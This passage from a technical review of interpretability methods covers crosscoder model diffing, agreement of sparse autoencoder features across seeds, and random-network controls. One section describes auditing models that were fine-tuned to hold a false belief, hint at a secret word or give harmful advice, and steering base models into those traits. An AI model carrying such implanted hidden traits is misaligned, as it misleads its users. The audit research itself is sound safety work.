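BatchTopK avoids most false differences, but it is biased toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK favors this latent over one that lowers the loss by 1.0 on the chat model alone, even though the second latent explains more about the chat model. When the researchers chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more chat-specific latents than before.

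*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias by dividing the dictionary before training. In its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), some latents can reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest are shared. A latent reserved for A has its direction for B fixed at zero, and errors in reconstructing B don't affect its training. The main version has 131,072 latents and reserves 5%, or 6,554, for each model.

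They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions, 102 of which were exclusive to one of two simulated models. DFCs recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard BatchTopK crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts. All the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in DFCs. Short training could therefore be one reason crosscoders miss real differences.

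The gain usually came with more false positives. Some reserved latents represented concepts that both simulated models had, and others matched no known concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false one. That is reasonable if researchers check the candidates, but a latent's place in the reserved part of the dictionary is, on its own, only weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

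The norm score can't help with those checks, because the researchers fixed one of each reserved latent's directions at zero, which makes every reserved latent score exactly 0 or 1. Even a DFC trained on two copies of the same model would have 6,554 latents reserved for each copy. Any that stayed active would look exclusive, and some could be decoupled versions of the same concepts. The researchers also chose the number of exclusive latents, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

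### A score from outside the crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore score exclusivity with a method that doesn't use the crosscoder's own matching of the two models:

1. Train a linear map, plus an offset, that predicts one model's activations from the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's decoder direction from its own model into the other model.
3. Steer both models, which means adding the direction to their activations as they write. Do this at strengths from 0 to 10 on three open prompts, such as "Tell me something".
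4. Have a language model rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the latent's effect didn't carry over to the other model at all. Latent scaling couldn't replace this procedure here because it compares one model's direction directly with the other model's activations, which makes sense only if both models use roughly the same coordinates. A base model and its chat version should share coordinates, but the two models compared here, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, are unrelated and don't.

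The DFC's reserved latents scored 5 more often than the latents with the most extreme norms in a standard crosscoder (500 per model), many of which scored 1. The two crosscoders' shared latents had nearly identical scores, so the DFC's latents weren't harder to translate in general. This is decent evidence that the partition helps to find exclusive directions. The comparison covered only latents that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect, so it doesn't show what share of all reserved latents is exclusive.

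A poor translation can also produce a high score. Training minimizes the map's average error, and a rare concept contributes little to that average, so the map could mistranslate a rare concept that both models have. Researchers could check for this by scoring rare latents that both models are known to share, or by building the map from text rich in the concept under study.

The method did find differences that matter to users. In Qwen, one reserved latent controls how closely answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and in Llama, another produces claims of American superiority. Both scored 5. In a second comparison, a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't expected. But they report that most of the reserved latents didn't capture a meaningful difference in behavior.

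Some findings depended on the random seed and the share of latents reserved. With 5% reserved, all three seeds found the broad Communist Party latent, but only two found the one for American superiority. Versions that reserved 1% or 3% missed some narrower latents about Chinese politics. So if a DFC finds no latent for a behavior, another seed or a larger partition may still find one.

Even if a latent passes all these tests, that doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for aligning with the Communist Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. They also report that DFCs can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is what crosscoders were first used to compare. In preliminary experiments they encountered "mirror features", which are presumably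 matching latents in the two reserved parts, much like decoupled pairs.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) returned to fine-tuned models with a crosscoder that puts more weight on differences between the base and fine-tuned models. It studied ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known trait, such as a false belief about baking cakes, a secret word to hint at, or a tendency to give harmful advice. This kind of fine-tuning changes activations only slightly, so representing the change does little to reduce an ordinary crosscoder's loss.

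Their crosscoder reserves some latents for structure that both models share and leaves the rest free to differ. Let $z$ hold the activations of the free latents, and let the columns of $D^{\text{ft}}$ and $D^{\text{base}}$ be their directions in the fine-tuned and base models. An added loss trains these latents to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations:

$$L_\Delta = \left\| (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{ft}} - D^{\text{base}})\, z \right\|^2.$$

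The training text also includes answers written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to detect.

For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three free latents with the most one-sided norms and checked whether their top examples and steering effects revealed the trait. These latents revealed it in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five, as different parts of the paper give different counts. BatchTopK can therefore miss real changes, so its result of zero new latents for the medical and reasoning models is hard to interpret. The comparison didn't include DFCs, and it changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss.

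A loss designed to find differences between models might also create them. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every free latent had nearly equal directions for the two copies, and the copy in the fine-tuned model's place accounted for 0.492 to 0.506 of their total length.

Passing this test is weak evidence, although failing it would have been worrying. On the same text, identical models have identical activations, so the added loss has a target of zero and pushes the two directions to be equal. The summed L1 penalty, which misled researchers on Gemma, also produced no exclusive latents on identical inputs in the Pythia experiments. A harder test would use two models that differ in some unimportant way, such as a little more training on ordinary web text, and check whether any latent appears to reveal a new trait.

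Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models with the latents they had found. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly answered no, but it answered yes once they added the latent's direction. The latents for harmful advice made the base models give harmful advice too. The effect was less specific for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, since steering its base model made the responses more affectionate toward animals in general.

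These results suggest that fine-tuning often makes an existing direction active in new situations rather than creating a new concept. They don't prove it, because narrow fine-tuning changes the later layers only slightly, so a direction that fine-tuning created could still have a similar effect in the base model. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations. One could tell them apart by searching a broad collection of text for passages where the base model's activations are strong along that direction. If such passages exist and concern the same concept, the base model already had it.

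## Does agreement between runs show that a feature belongs to the network?

Agreement between runs shows that a feature doesn't depend on whatever differed between them, which is usually the random seed. It doesn't show that the feature belongs to the network, because runs with the same training recipe also make the same systematic errors. For example, a second group's separately trained L1 crosscoder had the same kinds of false chat-only latents as the first.

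Researchers treated agreement as a sign of correctness from early on. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* compared dictionaries of different sizes because agreement between them had indicated correct features in toy models. More recently, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on the reasoning model ORZ-7B. An average of 93% of the latents matched across five seeds, which the paper gives as evidence that its features are not artifacts of the seed. The result supports that claim, but 15 latents have to merge most of what a layer represents, and all five runs could merge it in the same way.

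Write the direction that run $s$ finds as

$$d_s = v + b + \varepsilon_s,$$

where $v$ is the network's own direction, $b$ is the error that the recipe produces in every run, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the error that varies with the seed. The difference between two runs is $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. The recipe's error cancels, so comparing seeds can't reveal it, however many runs there are.

Feature hedging is a case where $b$ is easy to calculate. If the general feature occurs alone as often as it occurs with the specific one, the formula puts the best direction for the earlier SAE's single latent about 32 degrees from the general feature. Every well-trained run finds this direction, so the runs agree perfectly on a latent whose similarity to the general feature is only 0.85.

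### The direction shared by latents that almost never fire

SAEs trained on a real network with different random seeds have learned the same direction, which the training recipe probably produced. Bricken and colleagues reported that most latents in their widest SAEs belonged to an "ultralow density cluster" of latents that fired very rarely and had no obvious interpretation. When Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, most of the latents fell into such a cluster. Nearly all of their encoder vectors pointed the same way, with 97.5% having a similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average, though the latents' decoder directions had little in common.

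Nanda then trained a second SAE with a different seed. It had a similar cluster, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a similarity of 0.96. Two random directions among 2,048 neurons typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this wasn't chance. Nanda concluded that the direction was probably "a true thing about the model", but couldn't work out what it meant.

In February 2024, Anthropic's Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered an explanation based on the SAE's training:

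1. The SAE subtracts its offset $c$ from each activation vector before encoding it.
2. Some of the network's neurons are only weakly active on any text. For such a neuron $j$, the encoder receives roughly the same nonzero number, about $-c_j$, on every token.
3. Whenever a latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes its value down. Training can do this by lowering the latent's bias, or by giving the weakly active neurons weights of the opposite sign to their constant inputs, which has the same effect as a lower bias. It does both.
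4. A latent that has found a useful decoder direction also gets a push from the reconstruction error, which keeps its weights on other neurons large. A latent that never finds one loses those weights and keeps only the ones on the weakly active neurons.

Suppose two weakly active neurons always supply the inputs −0.3 and −0.4. Two latents start with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on these neurons, so their similarity is zero. Each time a latent fires, the penalty adds a small multiple of (0.3, 0.4) to its weights. Once these additions total (6, 8) for each latent, the weights are (7, 8) and (6, 9), with a similarity of 0.99. The two neurons now lower the latents' values by 5.3 and 5.4, so the latents rarely fire.

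The final direction depends on the constant inputs and hardly at all on the starting weights, so different seeds would agree on it. The explanation also fits the scattered decoder directions, because a latent that rarely fires gets few decoder updates. Anthropic found these decoder directions indistinguishable from random ones.

Anthropic calls this a possible explanation, though it confirmed some of the implications on larger models. It also found that almost every other latent has similar weights on the same weakly active neurons. The rare latents differ mainly in that they have little weight on other neurons.

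A commenter on Nanda's post had already suggested that these latents were dying, and that they converged because each was moving toward a boundary with nearly all the data on one side. Several such boundaries could exist, which would explain why a new cluster formed around a different direction when Nanda forced an SAE to avoid the shared one. But the commenter also predicted that the latents would fire less and less often, whereas Nanda saw them fire more often late in training, so the details remain uncertain.

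Nanda's conclusion was partly right, because which neurons are weakly active depends on the network. But nothing suggests that the network uses the shared direction as a feature, and on Anthropic's account, those neurons give rise to a shared direction only because of the subtraction and the penalty. Changing the training recipe would have been a better test than changing the seed. Nanda later used the same settings on the MLP output of a two-layer model and found dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. This fits Anthropic's account, since the entries of an MLP output aren't neurons, but the network was also different.

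These latents matched only in the encoder, so the usual comparison of decoder directions would not have counted them as shared. Paulo and Belrose require both the encoder and decoder to match, which also protects against this mistake.

### One seed for every Gemma Scope SAE

Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. To trace how features develop from one layer of Gemma 2 to the next, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs for neighboring layers one to one, minimizing the squared difference between their weights. Before matching, they divided each latent's encoder weights by its JumpReLU threshold and multiplied its decoder direction by the same threshold. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the weights reflect the scale of each layer's activations.

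A language model then compared published descriptions of the paired latents. In the first ten layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning, but the share that did rose after that, and features stayed recognizably similar over about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer, using the matched latents to estimate its output. From the tenth layer on, this did little damage to Gemma's predictions.

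However, Paulo and Belrose reported that these SAEs all shared a seed. Those of the same size presumably started with the same weights, so latent 500 at layer 19 and latent 500 at layer 20 would have started with the same direction. Neighboring layers of the residual stream have similar activations because each layer only adds to a running sum. The two latents could therefore develop in parallel and match at the end of training, even if SAEs with other seeds would have learned neither.

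One of Balagansky and colleagues' own results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Pairing latents by number gave a high error on all the weights, but it should have worked well if latents mostly kept what they inherited from a shared start. The error is an average, so a sizable minority of latents could still have kept their numbers. Counting the pairs with equal numbers in the best matching would show whether they did, since a random pairing has only one such pair on average, whatever the dictionary size.

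The descriptions and the layer-skipping test support the finding that these particular SAEs correspond to each other, even if the shared seed caused the correspondence. But the seed weakens the further conclusion that the features themselves persist through Gemma, because that requires SAEs with unrelated starting weights to match as well. Within one layer of Pythia-70M, Li's runs had 30% close matches with a shared start and 20% without one, which gives a rough idea of the possible effect.

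No one appears to have published a rerun with separately seeded Gemma SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't discuss the seeds of those SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues, a group that includes Balagansky and Gavrilov, came closest to a rerun. They trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2 and checked which latents had a counterpart in the next layer with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. Most of the latents with a counterpart were stable, meaning that they reappear in nearly every run on their own layer.

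They don't say whether SAEs on different layers shared seeds, but this should matter less for stable latents. If nearly every seed finds a direction at layer 7, a match at layer 8 doesn't depend on the two SAEs sharing a seed. This argument holds only for close matches, because two directions that each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third can be at right angles to each other. Still, the matches are reasonable evidence that some features persist across layers, at least in GPT-2.

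### Archetypal SAEs and the case for stability

Some methods aim to make SAEs agree across runs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a tool for transparency and accountability can't give a different explanation on each run. In one of the paper's examples, an SAE's second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run. The paper adds that a direction unlike any real activation may have no meaningful effect when researchers use it to probe the network.

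Their solution is to build decoder directions out of real activations. They first use k-means clustering to summarize the activations as a set of cluster centers, $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centers. The term $\Lambda$ lets each direction move a limited distance away from that average. Training changes $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

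Fel and colleagues tested whether the resulting concepts were correct as well as stable. They made 12 sets of images, each image a collage of four objects, and checked whether single latents could detect the objects. The table compares these accuracies with stability, the average similarity after one-to-one matching, on the vision model DINOv2. It includes two older dictionary-learning methods based on matrix factorization:

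| Method | Stability | Explained variance | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.895 | 81% |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 0.839 | 80% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.674 | 83% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 0.555 | 76% |
| Archetypal SAE with $\Lambda$ | 0.927 | 0.893 | 94% |

The archetypal SAE combines high stability with the best accuracy in the table, but stability doesn't bring accuracy by itself. Convex NMF was the most stable method and the least accurate, while the TopK SAE was much less stable and more accurate. The stability and accuracy columns come from different data and dictionary sizes, so they don't measure the same dictionaries. Principal component analysis has essentially one answer for a given dataset, so rerunning it gives perfect agreement, yet its accuracy was 80%.

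The agreement between archetypal SAE runs also has a simpler explanation. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every run starts with its decoder set to the same cluster centers, so the distance between two runs' dictionaries is zero before training begins. They distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starts move toward the same solution. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

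They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start and measured the distance between runs, defined as 1 minus the average matched similarity:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

A shared start was enough to produce the agreement. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starts on Pythia-160M, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence in this test, though 50 million tokens is a short run, and they used one layer and one set of hyperparameters.

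They also found a problem with the similarity score. If all activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, so do the cluster centers, and the angles between them are small. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average similarity between the real cluster centers was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2 before subtracting the mean, and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their data, which would remove this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardization step in the public code.

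The accuracy results don't depend on agreement between runs, so none of this refutes them. They might come from the constraint or from the k-means initialization, and training a TopK SAE with the same initialization would show which. The results also may not carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, which is consistent with the low explained variance on Pythia.

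### Joint training, ordering and pooling

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs in parallel and encourage them to learn similar features. They do this because, on synthetic data, features found by several SAEs were more likely to correspond to real ones. The method helped SAEs recover the known features in the synthetic data, and it improved reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2 small.

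The recovery of known features is good evidence that agreement can usefully guide training. The improvement on GPT-2 is weaker evidence that the learned dictionary is correct, since a wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations better than the right one. Once the loss rewards agreement between SAEs, their agreement is no longer independent evidence about any one latent. To get independent evidence, researchers would have to compare them with an SAE trained separately.

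*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* makes the latents learn in a fixed order, much as Matryoshka SAEs do with groups of latents. This leaves fewer equivalent solutions that different runs could reach. But ordering may also cause the hedging seen in Matryoshka SAEs. If it does, runs with different seeds would agree partly because they all learn the same mixture of features.

Pooling keeps the runs independent and combines them afterwards. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) simply join the dictionaries of several SAEs in one version of their ensembles. Gerasimov and colleagues remove near-duplicates first, keep the 16,384 latents that reappear most often, and train the result briefly. They compared this pooled SAE with a standard one on four tests:

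| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one classifier but not others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as the standard one and was more stable. It did slightly better on tests of what latents detect and slightly worse on tests of what happens when they are removed. Selecting for agreement therefore did little harm, but it didn't clearly improve correctness either. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often was much worse at reconstruction than even one trained from random weights for the same short time.

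In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung take another approach, forcing the inner product of each latent's encoder vector and decoder direction to be 1. They noticed that in ordinary SAEs the two are almost at right angles for many latents, and that these latents tend to be uninterpretable. They report that their SAE has better reconstruction, almost no dead latents and more consistency across seeds. The method neither requires a common starting point nor rewards runs for agreeing, so agreement still shows that separate runs converged. However, the runs may have converged on an error that the new constraint shares with other recipes.

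### Disagreement doesn't prove a feature false

Suppose a network has 60,000 equally useful features and each dictionary has room for 15,000. If each run picks a random subset, two runs will share only about a quarter of their latents, even if every latent is correct. A researcher who kept only the latents found in both runs would discard about three quarters of the correct latents from each run.

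In Paulo and Belrose's SAE runs, a latent had a 42% chance of reappearing in one other run. If that chance were the same for every latent, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have been missing from all eight other runs, but about 35% were. A large group of latents must therefore almost never reappear. They could be a small sample from an enormous number of rare features, or they could be arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations. The agreement rates are consistent with both explanations.

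Some latents without a counterpart are easy to interpret, like the one for country names in Supreme Court citations. Another responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and a language model given its description predicted where it fired with 91% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for the contrast between the two SAEs, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

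On average, latents that reappear across runs are easier to interpret. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, stable latents were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score when their activity was predicted from a description. So agreement is useful for deciding which latents to examine first. But a lack of agreement is a poor reason to reject a latent, particularly a rare one, without testing what it does in the network.

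### What agreement supports

If runs differ only in their random seed, agreement between them supports the claim that the training recipe reliably produces the latent on that network and text. It rules out a lucky draw of starting weights as the explanation only if the runs started from different weights. Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, while Fel and colleagues' archetypal runs kept the decoder's starting weights fixed and varied the data order.

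Matched latents from two runs may also point in similar directions but have different effects on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether removing either latent in a matched pair changes the output in the same way, and reporting both how many pairs pass this test and how many have high cosine similarity. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

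Varying the recipe tests for errors that every seed shares. Peng and colleagues did both on a Gemini embedding model. They compared SAEs of the same size with different seeds, and also counted the latents that had a match in every larger dictionary they trained:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
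| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At least 32% of the latents in the smallest SAE must have reappeared with another seed but been missing from at least one of the larger dictionaries. Hedging in the small dictionary could produce this pattern. A latent that is missing from a larger dictionary may still be a reasonable summary of several features, but agreement between seeds would have made it look like a single feature.

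If two runs use different recipes but the same seed, some of their agreement can still come from the shared initialization. Varying both the recipe and the seed rules this out, but makes it harder to tell why a feature fails to match. Agreement is most informative between recipes that tend to make opposite errors, such as a narrow dictionary, which mixes related features, and a wide one, which leaves gaps in general features. It is weaker evidence if the recipes share a bias. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, across several sparsity rules, so similar gaps in different SAEs could all come from the preference for fewer active latents.

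Even agreement across seeds and recipes can come from the training text. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different seeds and an SAE on each. Both SAEs had a latent for Arabic script, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. But both networks had learned from the same dataset, and Arabic script would stand out in it even if neither network used the distinction. The earlier test of setting the latent to zero gives better evidence that the network uses the feature.

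## What do untrained networks, randomized tools and synthetic data reveal?

SAEs trained on a network that has learned nothing can get high interpretability scores, and an SAE with a partly random dictionary can match a fully trained one on some standard tests. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned. However, SAEs with a completely random encoder or decoder did clearly worse than trained ones on several measures.

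These results come from three controls, each of which replaces one part of the experiment:

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | Where a surviving result could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The network's learned weights | Text, architecture, SAE recipe | The text, the architecture or the SAE |
| Randomized tool | Training of the SAE's encoder or decoder | Network, text, the rest of the recipe | The part of the SAE that still trains, or the size of the dictionary |
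| Synthetic data | Network and text, replaced by known features | SAE recipe | The known features, so any error belongs to the SAE |

Researchers had used similar controls on older tools. In 2018, they computed saliency maps (images showing which pixels affect a network's output) for networks with random weights, and in 2019, they trained probes (classifiers that take a network's activations as input) on random labels.

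### SAEs on networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of those two also kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

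They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, replacing the embedding of each token with a new random vector, so that repeats of the same token had different vectors.

A language model first described each latent from texts on which the latent fired. It then received new texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether these were the tokens on which the latent fires. The latent's score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Heap and colleagues averaged the scores of 100 latents per SAE.

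On the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for meaningless input stayed near chance. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random networks. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern.

The random networks' latents were mostly simple. In one untrained network, a latent in layer 4 fired on the word "papers" and another in layer 12 fired on "trainers". Such latents can arise because a token starts from the same embedding each time it occurs, and a random network applies the same fixed function to every input. The token's activations in later layers are therefore similar across occurrences, and an SAE can assign it a latent. Random embeddings work as well as trained ones, as long as each token has its own fixed embedding.

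Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why sparse structure survives random weights. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. Random layers may also add apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and found that SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely when the input was unstructured Gaussian data as when it was made from sparse features. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

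The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens did separate trained networks from random ones. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$ is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and about 2.1 if it fires equally on eight tokens. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, though, because it was also high for the meaningless input.

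Earlier studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and another group found that SAEs extracted much more from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap on their smallest models, with lower scores for the random versions. They suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The SAEs on the largest model had 262,144 latents, about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, while those on the smallest had 32,768, less than one per token. Dictionary size probably doesn't fully explain the larger gap, because an eightfold change in size on Pythia-160M left the scores much the same.

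### What an interpretability score leaves out

This kind of score tests whether a description predicts when a latent fires. A latent for the word "papers" can score very well, since the description only has to name the word. The score does not take into account how abstract the latent is, its decoder direction, or its effect on the network. An SAE with mostly single-word latents can therefore have the same average score as one with a mixture of simple and abstract latents.

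In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that several interpretability researchers thought the random-network results were valid but that the scoring pipeline explained part of them. The pipelines differ in ways that affect what counts as a high score. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't, so always giving the same answer scores 0.5.

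Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test with 14 texts per latent: two with very strong activations, ten sampled according to activation strength, and two random ones. If the first 12 all activate the latent, a judge that always answers "yes" scores at least 12/14, or 0.86. A mean of 0.85 would therefore be unremarkable on this test, though it would be impressive on the first one.

Heap and colleagues still used the same test for trained and untrained networks, so this doesn't undermine their comparison. But it does mean that a score needs to be compared with a baseline from the same pipeline. They say a high average score can't show that SAEs learn anything extra from trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

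### Stability separates trained GPT-2 from random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a randomly initialized GPT-2, using the same SAE settings as for the trained one. On the trained network, a large share of latents reappeared in nearly every run across a wide range of similarity thresholds. On the random network, that share was far smaller and most latents were unstable. Automatic interpretation could still give the random network's latents high scores, although this may be partly because the test's baseline score is high.

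Latents for single words can fail to reappear in another run, even though every run sees the same words. One possible reason is that these SAEs had to use 64 latents on every token. One or a few could identify the token, and the rest would have to fit the remaining variation. In a random network, that variation comes from arbitrary mixtures of the token's position and its neighbors, so different runs could divide it differently. The dictionary also had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, too few for each token to have its own.

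This is good evidence that most of the agreement between seeds on GPT-2 depends on something the network acquired in training, since the text, architecture and SAE recipe were the same in both cases. However, training also changes the size and overall shape of the activations, which could make an SAE's errors more reproducible as well as its successes. Heap and colleagues found that random networks with weights on the trained scale resembled the trained network more than freshly initialized ones did. Repeating the stability test on such networks would show how much of the difference comes from scale alone.

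The control is also weak evidence about any single latent. A latent for "papers" that appears in both networks may still represent a word the trained network uses, and a latent that appears only in the trained network could be a mixture of learned features.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the SAE partly random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

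- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder trains normally.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder vectors stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder train.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, which the earlier test of lazy training used, each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. After each training step, the method moves any direction that has gone too far back to the limit.

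They tested these SAEs on explained variance, an interpretability score, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing used the one or five most relevant latents to detect concepts such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing tried to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, it replaced some of Paris's latent activations with those of another city to change the country Paris is in, but not the language people speak there.

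For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active per token, the average results over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
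| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Their table shows that no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. In an online summary, they describe the frozen parts as "randomly initialized and never trained". That is true of the fully frozen SAEs, but the soft-frozen decoder does train within its limit.

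Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE reconstructed better than the fully frozen variants, with significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. With three seeds per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is only weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of those latents still had coherent descriptions, even though their encoder vectors were random.

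### The floor of each test

Small gaps are hard to interpret without knowing what a useless SAE would score. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first and succeed at the second.

In one failed run on Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, but it still scored 0.485 at editing. Fully trained SAEs on the same layer scored only about 0.53. The editing test can therefore barely separate good SAEs from useless ones on that layer, or on layer 19 of Gemma, where trained SAEs scored 0.51.

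The test gives a wider range of scores on layer 12 of Gemma. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above the floor, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. In one-latent probing, however, the frozen decoder did nearly as well as the trained SAE, scoring 0.19 above guessing compared with 0.22.

Probing depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. The version with a frozen decoder has a normally trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't come from a random tool. The version with a frozen encoder is the better test. It scored 0.14 above guessing, which suggests that a large enough set of random detectors will include some that happen to track a concept. Korznikov and colleagues reach the same conclusion about dictionary size.

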